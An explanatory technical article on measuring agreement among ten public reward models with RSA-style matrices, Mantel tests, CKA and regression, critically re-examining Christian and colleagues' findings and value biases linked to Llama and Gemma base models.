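Here i and j are two reward models, and β₁ is the extra agreement that goes with a shared base model when the other factors are equal. The best-fitting version of this regression kept only the base model and RewardBench rank.

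Each theoretical matrix involves choices that can affect the result. The size formula gives 0.05 for a pair with 27 and 8 billion parameters and 0.04 for a pair with 27 and 2 billion, but 0.5 for a pair with 3 and 2 billion, so it mostly separates pairs of nearly equal size from the rest. A formula based on the ratio of sizes would spread the pairs more evenly. "Same base model" is also ambiguous. If Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 count as different base models, 10 of the 45 pairs share one, but if they count as one, 21 do.

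| | Classical RSA | Version for reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Rows and columns | Stimuli | Reward models |
| One entry | How differently one system responds to two stimuli | How similarly two models rank the same responses |
| Observed matrices | One for each system | One for the whole group |
| Subject of the theories | The stimuli | The models' origins and quality |

Researchers studying reward models still use classical RSA's method of comparing an observed matrix with matrices derived from theories. They don't need its original technique of comparing two systems indirectly, through the dissimilarities between each system's responses to the same stimuli. Each reward model gives a response one number, so researchers can correlate two models' scores directly.

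Classical RSA would give wrong answers if applied to the scores. Suppose one model scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 2 and 1. The differences between responses are the same size in both models, so their dissimilarity matrices are identical, even though the models rank every pair in opposite order. Computing tau directly on the scores correctly gives −1.

Neuroscientists already use matrices whose rows are systems. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of similarity methods in brain imaging, groups studies by whether they compare stimuli, individuals or brain regions. A tutorial by Chang describes intersubject RSA, which relates differences in people's brain activity to other differences between them. Nili and colleagues build a similar matrix by correlating the dissimilarity matrices of many brain regions and models with one another.

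### Drawing the matrix as a map

Forty-five values are hard to take in at once, so researchers often draw them with multidimensional scaling (MDS). The algorithm gives each reward model a point on a plane and moves the points until the distances on the map match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. One common measure of the mismatch is

stress = √(Σ(dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² / Σδᵢⱼ²)

where δᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of models i and j, such as 1 − τ, and dᵢⱼ is their distance on the map. A stress of 0 means that the map is exact.

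Most matrices do not fit exactly on a plane. For example, if four models all agree with one another at a tau of 0.5, their points should all be equally far apart, which is impossible for four points on a plane. The best map is a square with sides of 0.43 and diagonals of 0.60, so two of the six pairs look 41% further apart than the other four.

Distances on a good MDS map are still informative. In an example from Nili and colleagues, they correlated at 0.94 with the values in the matrix. Directions on the map are arbitrary, because rotating or mirroring it doesn't change the distances. *Similarity-based representation factorization* (2026) notes that the axes of such maps are often difficult to interpret beyond the first few dimensions.

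Reward models lay closer together on Christian and colleagues' map if they were similar in size or shared a base model or developer. The map alone cannot show which of these factors explains the closeness. Nili and colleagues treat such maps as descriptive because the maps reflect noise as well as signal, and they use statistical tests to draw conclusions.

### Which cells to count

A matrix for ten models has 100 cells, but only the 45 above the diagonal belong in the analysis. The ten on the diagonal compare each model with itself, so tau and every theoretical similarity are always 1 there. Including those cells would add support for any theory.

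Including the diagonal can have a large effect. Suppose tau averages 0.5 over the 45 pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten of the pairs share a base model, and sharing one makes no difference to tau. The correlation between the observed matrix and the base-model matrix is then 0 over the 45 pairs but 0.43 over all 100 cells, with an ordinary p-value of about 0.00001. The diagonal inflates the correlation even more for a factor that measures closeness, because the factor's values elsewhere are mostly small. For ten models ranked 1 to 10 on a leaderboard, the rank formula above would correlate at 0.73 with agreement even if rank and agreement were unrelated.

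The 45 cells below the diagonal repeat the ones above it. Including them leaves the correlation unchanged but doubles the apparent sample size. A correlation of 0.25 has an ordinary p-value of 0.10 with 45 pairs and 0.02 with 90.

### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

Even the 45 distinct pairs are not independent, because each model appears in nine of them. If one model scores very short answers unusually high, all nine of its taus will be low for the same reason. An ordinary regression would treat them as nine separate pieces of evidence.

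The loss of information is easiest to calculate for average agreement. Each pair shares a model with 16 of the other 44 pairs. If ρ is the correlation between the taus of two pairs that share a model, and pairs with no model in common are uncorrelated, then the 45 pairs carry as much information as

45 / (1 + 16ρ)

independent ones. For ρ = 0.25 that is 9 pairs, and for ρ = 0.5 it is 5.

How much this distorts a regression coefficient depends on how the factor is spread over the models. Suppose three models with the same base model were trained better than the rest, so they agree more with every other model. The three pairs among them will have high taus, which will raise the coefficient for sharing a base model even though better training caused the agreement. If every base model had the same number of reward models, general tendencies like this would largely cancel out. Public reward models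 are rarely spread so evenly across base models, so ordinary p-values are usually too small.

### Shuffling the models' names

The Mantel test avoids the assumption of independent pairs. The biostatistician Nathan Mantel published it in 1967 as a way to check whether cases of a disease that occur close together in space also occur close together in time. For reward models, the researcher first computes the correlation between the observed matrix and a theoretical matrix over the 45 pairs. The next step is to shuffle the ten models' names on one of the matrices, which reorders its rows and columns together, and to compute the correlation again. After 9,999 shuffles, the p-value is

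p = (1 + number of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one) / 10,000

If 12 shuffles match or beat the real correlation, p is 0.0013.

Shuffling the model names keeps each model's nine taus together. A model that disagrees with every other model still does so under its new name, so the shuffled correlations contain the same dependence as the real one. Shuffling the 45 values individually would destroy that dependence and make the p-values too small again.

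Neuroscientists use the same test with stimuli in place of models, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe it as a common way to check whether two dissimilarity matrices are related. The test needs a reasonable number of stimuli. Nili and colleagues point out that six stimuli have only 720 orderings. Their toolbox requires at least 20 because no one had validated the procedure for very small numbers, so a set of ten reward models would be too small for it.

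Category factors make the shortage worse, since many shuffles produce the same theoretical matrix. With five models on one base and five on another, there are only 126 ways to form the groups, so p can't be lower than 0.008. With three and three, there are only ten ways, so no result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test also assumes that the names are interchangeable if the theory is false, which is doubtful for reward models. If developers affect agreement and base models don't, two models from the same developer are still not interchangeable with two from different developers. A Mantel test for the base model may then give a low p-value because developers tend to stay with one base model. Chang gives a similar warning about the shuffling test for intersubject RSA.

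### Separating several factors

A regression with several theoretical matrices needs a more careful shuffling method to test each factor separately. Shuffling the names on the observed matrix breaks its connection with all the factors at once, so a low p-value shows only that at least one of them is related to agreement. For the same reason, Nili and colleagues rule out simple label shuffling for deciding which of two theories fits better.

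Researchers who study social networks face this problem too, because each person appears in many relationships. One of their solutions, applied to the base model, starts with a regression that predicts the base-model matrix from the developer and size matrices. The residuals are the part of base-model sharing that the other two factors cannot predict. The researcher shuffles the names on this residual matrix, puts it into the main regression with the unchanged developer and size matrices, and records the test statistic for the base model. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the statistic gets by chance while the relations between agreement and the other factors stay intact.

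Shuffling cannot separate factors that always occur together. In January 2025, for example, the models near the top of RewardBench included three Gemma 2 models with 27 billion parameters and three Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. These six models form 15 pairs, of which six share both base model and size and nine share neither. Base model and size are therefore the same variable in this group, and no regression could separate their effects.

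When factors overlap only partly, the regression can estimate their separate effects, but imprecisely. If two theoretical matrices correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Both factors may then look insignificant even though together they explain most of the variation, and leaving out one reward model may reverse which of them appears to matter. The regression also tends to attribute some of the less accurately measured factor's effect to the other factor. A high p-value in such a regression is therefore weak evidence that a factor has no effect.

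RewardBench rank raises a different difficulty because it is partly a result of the other factors. A better base model may produce a more accurate reward model, and accuracy alone raises agreement. Holding rank constant removes this part of the base model's influence, so the analysis measures only the influence that doesn't go through benchmark performance, rather than the base model's total effect.

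The regression leaves out preference data. Christian and colleagues say that poor documentation of training data makes it hard to trace a reward model's behaviour to particular choices in its development. Part of the data's effect will appear in the developer's coefficient if developers reuse their own datasets, and in the base model's coefficient if everyone who builds on the same base model tends to use the same dataset.

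### Criticism of RSA

The best-known objection to RSA is that two systems can have similar matrices for unrelated reasons. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed two systems that process objects in fundamentally different ways. In one, the similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between their features, and in the other it depends on the angle between them. The systems' matrices were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles, because distance and angle happened to be related in that set. The same two systems had a low correlation for a set of dogs and aeroplanes, where distance and angle were not related in this way.

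They call the first result a mimic effect and the second a modulation effect. In further studies, they found that both can occur in real recordings from human and monkey brains. They also argue that the usual precautions against confounds, such as cross-validation, may not be enough.

Both effects can occur when researchers measure agreement between reward models. Suppose one model rewards length and another rewards accuracy. The tau between them is 1 on a set of responses where the longer response to each prompt is always the more accurate one, and about 0 on a set where length and accuracy are unrelated. Two models can therefore agree closely on a single set of responses while rewarding different things.

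Other critics focus on what the matrices leave out. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) applied RSA to small networks, each trained to report two features of its input. Biases in how the networks represent features substantially distorted the expected pattern, in which networks trained on the same two features look most alike. Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA cannot settle whether a network works as the brain does, partly because the framework allows several measures of similarity. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) adds symmetries among the stimuli to the known confounds.

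Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that estimating activity patterns from noisy brain scans introduces spurious structure into the similarity matrix. This criticism applies much less to reward models, because their scores come from a calculation that anyone can repeat with only small numerical differences.

Defenders of RSA can answer that it was meant to compare the geometry of responses, meaning which stimuli a system treats as similar, and not the mechanism behind them. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers are careful to make only this narrower claim. For reward models, the corresponding claim is that two models rank a given set of responses similarly. This claim holds whatever causes the agreement, and it may be all that matters for best-of-N sampling from the same kind of responses. But agreement on one set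 is a poor guide to how the models would rank other kinds of response.

Better statistics address part of the objection. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) introduced methods that generalise to new subjects and new stimuli at the same time, by resampling both. The equivalent for reward models would be to resample both the models and the prompts, which a study with a single prompt cannot do. (If a resample contains the same model twice, the analysis has to leave out the tau between the two copies, just as it leaves out the diagonal.) Resampling prompts would reveal a result that depends on a few unusual prompts, but not a confound that runs through all of them.

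Changing the stimuli in controlled ways is the more convincing remedy. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, the same group recommends studies that manipulate images for theoretical reasons. This is easy to do with reward models, since a researcher can lengthen a response without making it more accurate and see which models score it higher.

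### Looking inside reward models

Before a reward model produces its score, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Two models' hidden states may differ in length, and their entries do not correspond, which is the problem RSA was designed for.

The most widely used alternative to RSA for artificial networks is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of one model's hidden states with a row for each response, and Y the same for a second model, both with column means of zero. The linear version is

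CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is close to RSA in that it compares two response-by-response matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain similarities instead of dissimilarities. It runs from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if someone rotates a model's hidden states or multiplies them all by the same number.

A high CKA does not guarantee that two reward models agree. A model's reward score depends on a single direction in its last hidden state, given by the output layer's weights w, whereas CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Two models could therefore have nearly identical hidden states but read out different directions. If each hidden state were one number, CKA would equal the square of Pearson's correlation, so a model and its exact opposite would have a CKA of 1.

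Low representational similarity doesn't prove that models disagree either. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that networks with nearly identical representations almost always performed alike, but that networks with different representations often had high functional similarity too.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, uses the direction w itself. For each layer, it calculates the score the model would give if its output layer were applied to that layer's hidden state instead of the last one. Subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score at each layer gives a curve showing how the preference develops. Nadaf compared the curves of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM on one representative pair of responses for each quality. They correlated at 0.85 for helpfulness,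 0.81 for safety and 0.84 for correctness. Nadaf presents these figures as motivation for a larger study across model sizes, not as a general result.

We would also expect correlations of that size from almost any two reward models that get a pair right, because both curves start near zero and end at a positive value. On average, the Skywork model's helpfulness curve reaches half its final height at 90% of the network's depth, and ArmoRM's at 73%. Two smooth power curves with those midpoints correlate at 0.89. Both models are also built on eight-billion-parameter Llama models with 32 layers, so the comparison would need a model from another family to provide any evidence about the base model's influence.

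Other measurements from the library point to differences between the models. Nadaf ranked the parts of each network by how much they contribute to the score. In the Skywork model, the top ten parts were largely the same for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. In ArmoRM, which produces 19 separate ratings, the overlaps were 0.43 to 0.67.

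The score does not necessarily depend on the parts that contribute a lot to it. To test this, Nadaf replaced the activity of each part during the preferred response with its activity during the rejected one and measured the change in the score. The rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM, on one pair of responses for each of three qualities. In the Skywork model's helpfulness example, the last layers contributed most, but replacing parts of the first two layers changed the score most.

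## Agreement among ten public reward models

Christian and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to ten public reward models. Every pair agreed more than chance would predict, but some agreed much more than others. In their regression, closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard explained most of this variation, and the base model explained a little. The agreement is well supported for one-word answers, but the explanation is less certain because they don't report whether the regression included the diagonal of the agreement matrix, and because several of the models share training data or weights.

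### Ten models and one question

The ten models are nine from RewardBench's top twenty plus the highest-ranked model with two billion parameters, chosen for a range of developers, base models and sizes.

| Rank, January 2025 | Rank, September 2025 | Model | Developer | Base model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | nicolinho | Gemma 2 | 27B |
| 3 | 4 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Skywork | Gemma 2 | 27B |
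| 5 | 6 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork | Gemma 2 | 27B |
| 10 | 11 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork | Llama 3.1 | 8B |
| 11 | 12 | QRM-Llama3.1-8B | nicolinho | Llama 3.1 | 8B |
| 12 | 13 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | LxzGordon | Llama 3.1 | 8B |
| 17 | 20 | GRM-Llama3-8B | Ray2333 | Llama 3 | 8B |
| 19 | 23 | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Ray2333 | Llama 3.2 | 3B |
| 20 | 24 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | RLHFlow | Llama 3 | 8B |
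| 31 | 40 | GRM-Gemma2-2B | Ray2333 | Gemma 2 | 2B |

Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", for a total of about 1.8 million scores. Scoring every token identifies each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, so the result doesn't depend on a sample of responses.

The Gemma and Llama vocabularies overlap only partly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by largely the same group, compares a Llama 3.2 model with a Gemma 2 model on their rankings of 85,517 tokens, about two thirds of Llama's vocabulary and one third of Gemma's.

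Eight of the ten models give their highest score to some spelling of "love". Skywork's Llama model puts "LIFE" first, and GRM-Llama3.2-3B puts "freedom" first. The rankings diverge further down. Skywork's Llama model ranks "disputed" third and "opinion" fourth. GRM-Llama3-8B gives its second-highest score to the marker that ends a text, and its top ten also contain ".Nullable", a piece of program code.

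The bottoms of the lists differ more. The lowest tokens for GRM-Llama3.2-3B are mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse", while those for GRM-Gemma2-2B are mostly words for violence and abuse. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first list reflects training for helpfulness and the second reflects training for harmlessness. But their later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describes a Gemma and a Llama model from one developer, with "love" and "freedom" at the top of their lists, as having the same preference data. If these are the same two models, the difference at the bottom probably has another source, and the base model is an obvious candidate.

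Both of these models also give very low scores to some terms for minority groups, even though the question is about the greatest thing ever. The researchers attribute this to preference data, where such words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected responses. Two models can pick up the same flaw this way, and the shared flaw counts as agreement under tau.

### What the rankings have in common

All 45 values of tau are positive, but they vary widely. The researchers repeated the comparison with Spearman's correlation and with rank-biased overlap, and the pattern hardly changed. Rank-biased overlap is a useful check because it gives more weight to the top of each list, while poor answers largely determine tau on a list like this.

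Part of the agreement comes from the models distinguishing pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Christian and colleagues matched tokens with two standard word lists that record emotional tone, and found that scores rose with positive tone. In eight of the ten models, scores differed more between mildly and very positive words than between mildly and very negative ones. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher.

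Many tokens, however, scored badly on both prompts, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible", so the two rankings were not mirror images. In a further search with one of the models, meaningless strings of code also scored badly on both prompts. A positive tau therefore partly reflects both models giving low scores to text that isn't an answer at all, which is weak evidence that they value the same things.

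Word frequency is the third shared element, and it is more relevant to the role of pretraining. Common English words scored higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt (at p < .05), in all ten for "best" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common, so the researchers controlled for emotional tone. The effect then held in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". They compare it to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, where people come to like what they see often, and suspect that it comes from the base model, which has learned how common each word is.

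If they are right, pretraining also makes reward models with *different* base models agree, because common words are common in every pretraining dataset. A theoretical matrix that gives such pairs a 0 for base model can't capture this effect. At most, it can show what sharing a particular base model adds to agreement.

### Models agree with each other more than with people

To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items based on Wikipedia entries and asks which they rank higher. By January 2025, the site had ranked some 7,500 items using about 1.8 million comparisons made by 12,515 users. The ten reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" These answers average about two words, so this part of the study goes beyond single tokens.

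The average tau was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking (range 0.22 to 0.39) and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means that a model ordered about 65% of pairs the same way people did, on average, and two models agreed on about 78%.

The models agree with each other far more than they would if each had simply learned roughly what people like. If each model's ranking were the human ranking plus errors unrelated to any other model's, and the underlying scores followed a normal distribution, two models that each have a tau of 0.29 with people would have a tau of only about 0.12 with each other. The measured tau is 0.55, so the models must share a good deal that the human ranking lacks.

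Noise in the human ranking could explain some of the gap, since it lowers a model's agreement with people but not with other models. To explain all of it, the noise would have to be so large that rankings from two independent runs of the website would correlate at only about 0.25. That is hard to believe because the average item has 479 comparisons, though a few items have as few as six.

A better objection is that the people and the models had different tasks. Users saw pictures, chose between two items and could answer by personal taste, and nobody knows how representative they are. The models answered a question about greatness from text alone. This seems to explain some of the differences. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. "Technology" was 47th or 48th for people and about 634th for the models, which ranked items such as "Unconditional love"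 and "Happiness" higher. Other differences are harder to excuse this way, such as the rank of "Black people", which was near 200th for people and near 6,600th in the models' average.

Despite a tau of 0.55, the models differed in which answer they ranked as the greatest thing ever. Five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranked "Compassion" first, the older Skywork Gemma model "Imagination", GRM-Llama3-8B "Sports bra", and ArmoRM the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Best-of-N sampling from this list would therefore return quite different answers depending on the model.

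### What the regression found

The regression used the one-token answers again, to find which pairs of models agree most. Two pairs illustrate how the four theoretical matrices work in practice.

| Factor | Similarity of models i and j | QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | GRM-Llama3.2-3B and GRM-Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 if the same, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developer | 1 if the same, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
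| Size | 1 / (1 + \|sizeᵢ − sizeⱼ\|), in billions | 1 | 0.50 |
| RewardBench rank | 1 / (1 + \|rankᵢ − rankⱼ\|) | 0.50 | 0.08 |

All four factors were associated with agreement when tested separately (p < .001 for each). When all four were in one regression, rank remained strongly significant (p < .0001), base model was marginal (p < .10), and developer and size were not significant (p > .10). A stepwise procedure, which adds and removes factors to find the best fit, kept rank and base model, with coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05. Together they accounted for 80% of the variation in tau (R² = .80).

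The coefficients must be in units of tau, because standardised coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05 could not give an R² above .55. So with rank held equal, sharing a base model goes with a tau 0.05 higher, or 2.5 more pairs in every hundred ordered the same way. The difference associated with rank is much larger. Neighbours on the leaderboard would have a tau about 0.28 higher than models ten places apart.

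Christian and colleagues find it unsurprising that closeness in rank predicts agreement so well, because RewardBench measures how closely every model matches the same outside standard. But if models agree because they are accurate, agreement should depend on how accurate the two models are, which closeness in rank measures poorly. For example, if some models are 94% accurate on a set of pairs and others are 88% accurate, with independent errors, two of the stronger models would agree on 89% of the pairs, one of each on 83%, and two of the weaker ones on only 79%, even though the weaker two are side by side in the ranking. A matrix of each two models' average accuracy would have tested the idea more directly.

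The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, restates the group's earlier result, reporting that the choice of base model accounts for over a quarter of the variance (R² = .27). This doesn't show a stronger effect than the coefficient of 0.05, because the two figures measure different things. The .27 is for the base model alone. The published numbers imply that adding the base model to a regression that already includes rank raises R² by only .01 to .04, so rank can also explain nearly all the variation that the base model explains by itself.

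### Was the diagonal included?

The researchers flattened the matrix before fitting the regression, but the paper doesn't say whether they first removed the ten diagonal cells. That choice matters a great deal for these models. The following calculation is not from the paper, and it needs only the information in the paper's table of models.

Take a 10 × 10 matrix with 1 in every diagonal cell and one constant, say 0.4, in the other 90. No pair of models agrees more than any other pair, so base model, developer, size and rank have nothing to explain. Now regress this matrix on one theoretical matrix over all 100 cells. The theoretical matrix also has 1s on its diagonal and mostly smaller numbers elsewhere, so the two match to some extent regardless. The constant cancels out, and the fit is

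R² = 0.09(1 − m)² / V

where m is the theoretical matrix's average over the 90 other cells and V is its variance over all 100. For rank, m is 0.148 and V is 0.0812, so R² is 0.09 × 0.725 / 0.0812, or .80.

| Theoretical matrix | Average similarity of two different models | R² when no pair differs from another |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench rank | 0.15 | .80 |
| Developer | 0.16 | .35 |
| Base model, with Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 separate | 0.22 | .26 |
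| Size | 0.36 | .19 |
| Base model, with all Llama 3 versions as one | 0.47 | .10 |

Leaderboard rank comes first among the four factors because its matrix is the closest to having values only on the diagonal. Even models next to each other on the leaderboard have a value of only 0.5, and most pairs are below 0.15. If the Llama versions were treated as separate, all four factors would also have ordinary p-values below .001, as in the paper.

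Two of these figures are uncomfortably close to published ones. The figure for rank is .80, the same as the published figure for rank and base model together. The figure for the base model is .26, and the published one is .27. This is a good reason to recheck the regression, though real agreement could produce the same numbers.

The published figures can also be checked against one another. In a regression with two factors, the coefficients, the overall R² and the overlap between the factors determine the R² of each factor alone. The published coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05 and the overall R² of .80 therefore imply an R² for the base model alone, given the overlap. That overlap depends on which cells the regression includes and on whether the Llama versions count as one base model.

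| Cells in the regression | Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | Implied R² for base model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs | Separate | .34 |
| 45 pairs | One base model | .37 |
| All 100 | Separate | .41 |
| All 100 | One base model | .28 |

Even allowing for rounding in the published coefficients, only the last row is consistent with the reported value of .27. This suggests that the regression included the diagonal and treated the Llama 3 versions as one base model. The evidence is circumstantial, because the .27 comes from a later paper and may have been calculated slightly differently.

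If this reading is correct, the match between .26 and .27 is a coincidence, because the constant matrix gives only .10 when Llama counts as one base model. The base model would then explain something that the diagonal can't. The sign of its coefficient also suggests this, since the published coefficient is positive, while a joint regression on the constant matrix gives a negative one.

The finding about rank would be more doubtful on this reading, because rank alone has an R² of .79 and would have an R² of .80 with the constant matrix, where there are no real differences between pairs.

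The coefficients for the 45 pairs alone depend heavily on the average tau between different models. If the average is 0.3, removing the diagonal would lower the rank coefficient from 0.69 to about 0.17 and raise the base-model coefficient from 0.05 to about 0.10. If the average is 0.4, the rank coefficient would be about 0.78 and the base-model coefficient about 0.04. The base model would be one of the main explanations of agreement in the first case, but a minor one in the second.

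Christian and colleagues have put their code and output data online, so anyone can settle the question by fitting the regression to the 45 pairs. Until someone does, we shouldn't conclude much from rank having "soaked up" the other factors. The tau values and the comparison with EloEverything don't depend on this regression.

### Shared weights and shared data

The regression treats the ten models as separate products that may share a base model or developer, but some are more closely related. For example, Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* reports that QRM-Gemma-2-27B uses Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, another of the ten, as its backbone, rather than starting from Google's Gemma 2. Dorka's method adds new outputs that predict a distribution for each of five qualities, and a gating network combines them into one score. The gating network also learned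 from Skywork's preference data.

The relationship is clear in the token rankings. The two models have the same twelve highest-scoring tokens in the same order, all of them spellings of "love" and "joy". The scores differ widely, with a mean of 1.9 for the QRM model and −9.3 for the Skywork one. The lowest-scoring tokens also differ, with mostly words for crime and abuse for the Skywork model and oddities such as "airlines" and "semesters" for the QRM model.

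In the regression, these two models have different developers, the same base model and the same size, and they are neighbours on the leaderboard. Any extra agreement from their shared weights therefore strengthens the estimated effects of base model, size and rank, and weakens that of developer. Only four of the 45 pairs are leaderboard neighbours, so this pair strongly influences the rank coefficient. Two of the other three also share a base model and a size, because they are drawn from the Llama 3.1 models at ranks 10 to 12.

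Reward models from different developers also had preference data in common. Skywork trained its first Gemma and Llama reward models on the same 80,000 pairs, which it had selected from public sources. Skywork's page for its second Gemma model lists a revised version of that dataset, as does Ray2333's page for the smallest of the ten models, *GRM-gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft*. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Ray2333 trained its Gemma and Llama models first on a mixture of 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork's data.

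At least six of the ten models, including Skywork's own three, have Skywork data somewhere in their training. These six form 15 of the 45 pairs. The regression has no matrix for shared data, so it can't measure how much of their agreement comes from that data. Because the data is so widespread, it may raise agreement across the whole group more than it explains differences in agreement between pairs. It could be part of why every tau is positive.

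### What these ten models can and cannot separate

Developer is the easiest of the four factors to separate from the base model. Seven of the 45 pairs share a developer, and only two of those seven are both Gemma or both Llama. Across all 45 pairs, sharing a developer has a slightly negative correlation (−0.16) with belonging to the same family. A large independent effect of developer should therefore have shown up. But a modest effect could easily go unnoticed, because seven pairs are few and models from different developers often share data or weights.

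Size is much harder to separate from family. All the Llama models have three to eight billion parameters, while three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion. The size and family matrices correlate at 0.69. The only exception to the pattern, GRM-Gemma2-2B, is also the lowest-ranked of the ten by a wide margin. If it disagrees with the large Gemma models, the cause could be its size or its lower accuracy, and either would make the influence of the base model look smaller than it is. Adding a few Gemma reward models with about nine billion parameters would help more than adding more with 27 billion.

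Ray2333's three models allow a more direct comparison, because they have the same developer and similar training. GRM-Llama3.2-3B is close in size to GRM-Gemma2-2B, which is from a different family, and shares a family with GRM-Llama3-8B, which is more than twice as large. If family matters more than size, GRM-Llama3.2-3B should agree more with the larger Llama model than with the small Gemma one. This is only one comparison, and rank is again a confounder, because in January 2025 the two Llama models were two places apart and the Gemma model was twelve places below the lower-ranked of them.

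Rank is a strange property to use in such an analysis because it depends on other models. Between January and September 2025, GRM-Llama3-8B fell from 17th to 20th place and GRM-Llama3.2-3B from 19th to 23rd. This would lower their similarity in the rank matrix from 0.33 to 0.25, although neither model had changed. The formula also gives models ranked 2nd and 3rd the same similarity as models ranked 19th and 20th, whatever the difference in accuracy. Using benchmark scores instead would avoid both problems.

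Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty of one leaderboard, and all ten are built on Gemma 2 or Llama 3. The results therefore may not apply to reward models with other bases, such as Qwen or InternLM, or to weaker models, which might agree less with one another. Ten models are also few for a regression with four factors.

The regression is also limited because it used only the "greatest thing ever" question. Each model's scores for "best" were highly correlated with its scores for "greatest", so the result probably doesn't depend on that one word. But testing whether the pattern extends to medical advice, code or refusals would require prompts on other subjects.

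One-word answers are also shorter than the responses that reward models are trained on and usually score, which run to whole sentences or pages. Christian and colleagues searched for high- and low-scoring longer responses on one model, GRM-Gemma2-2B, by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the score. The best three-token answer they found to the "greatest" prompt was essentially "LIFE". The worst consisted of code fragments, although this model's worst single tokens were mostly words for violence and abuse, so one-token results don't always carry over to longer answers. Because the search covered only one model, it doesn't show how far models agree on longer answers. The study's closest evidence on that comes from the EloEverything items, which are about two words each.

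## Value differences that follow the base model

Kendall's tau measures how closely two reward models agree, but it doesn't identify the words they disagree about. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (ICLR 2026) examines those words for the same ten public models. Llama-based reward models give relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The base models' own word probabilities differ in the same direction. This evidence can't show that the base model alone produces the disagreement, because the reward models also differ in size, data and training.

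### Word lists and prompts

Psychologists study people's concerns by counting the words they use, with dictionaries in which experts have sorted words by theme. The researchers used two of these dictionaries. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, which is pursuing individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which is forming and keeping relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2 (MFD2) covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. It lists both virtues and vices for each, but the researchers used only the virtues.

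Many Big Two entries are stems such as "achiev\*". Automatic completion would have turned "win\*" into "winter" and "wing", so the researchers completed the stems by hand and got 963 words. For the main comparison they kept only the nouns, because a reward model has to process each word separately.

They also expanded the 2025 study's three prompts, which asked for the greatest, best and worst thing ever, to 27 positive and 27 negative prompts. Each set combines three adjectives ("best", "greatest" and "most good", or their opposites) with three scopes ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a one-word answer.

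The negative prompts work as a control. A reward model that gives agency words high scores as answers to "the best thing" may have a preference for agency, or it may score those words highly whatever the question. When the prompt is about the worst thing, the scores should drop in the first case and stay high in the second.

For each reward model and prompt, the researchers took the median rank of the words in each category. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effects of base model, word category and prompt while grouping the data by reward model. The important term is the interaction among these three factors, which measures whether the Llama–Gemma difference in how agency words rank relative to communion words reverses between positive and negative prompts.

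### Agency and communion

On positive prompts, Llama-based models rank agency words higher than Gemma-based models do, and Gemma-based models rank communion words higher. On negative prompts, both differences reverse (p < .001).

The effect is moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a random case from the higher group would score higher than one from the lower group 61% to 62% of the time.

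The difference is easier to see at the top of the rankings. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models have on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models have 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Llama-based models therefore favor agency only relative to Gemma-based models, since their own top ten still contains more communion words than agency words.

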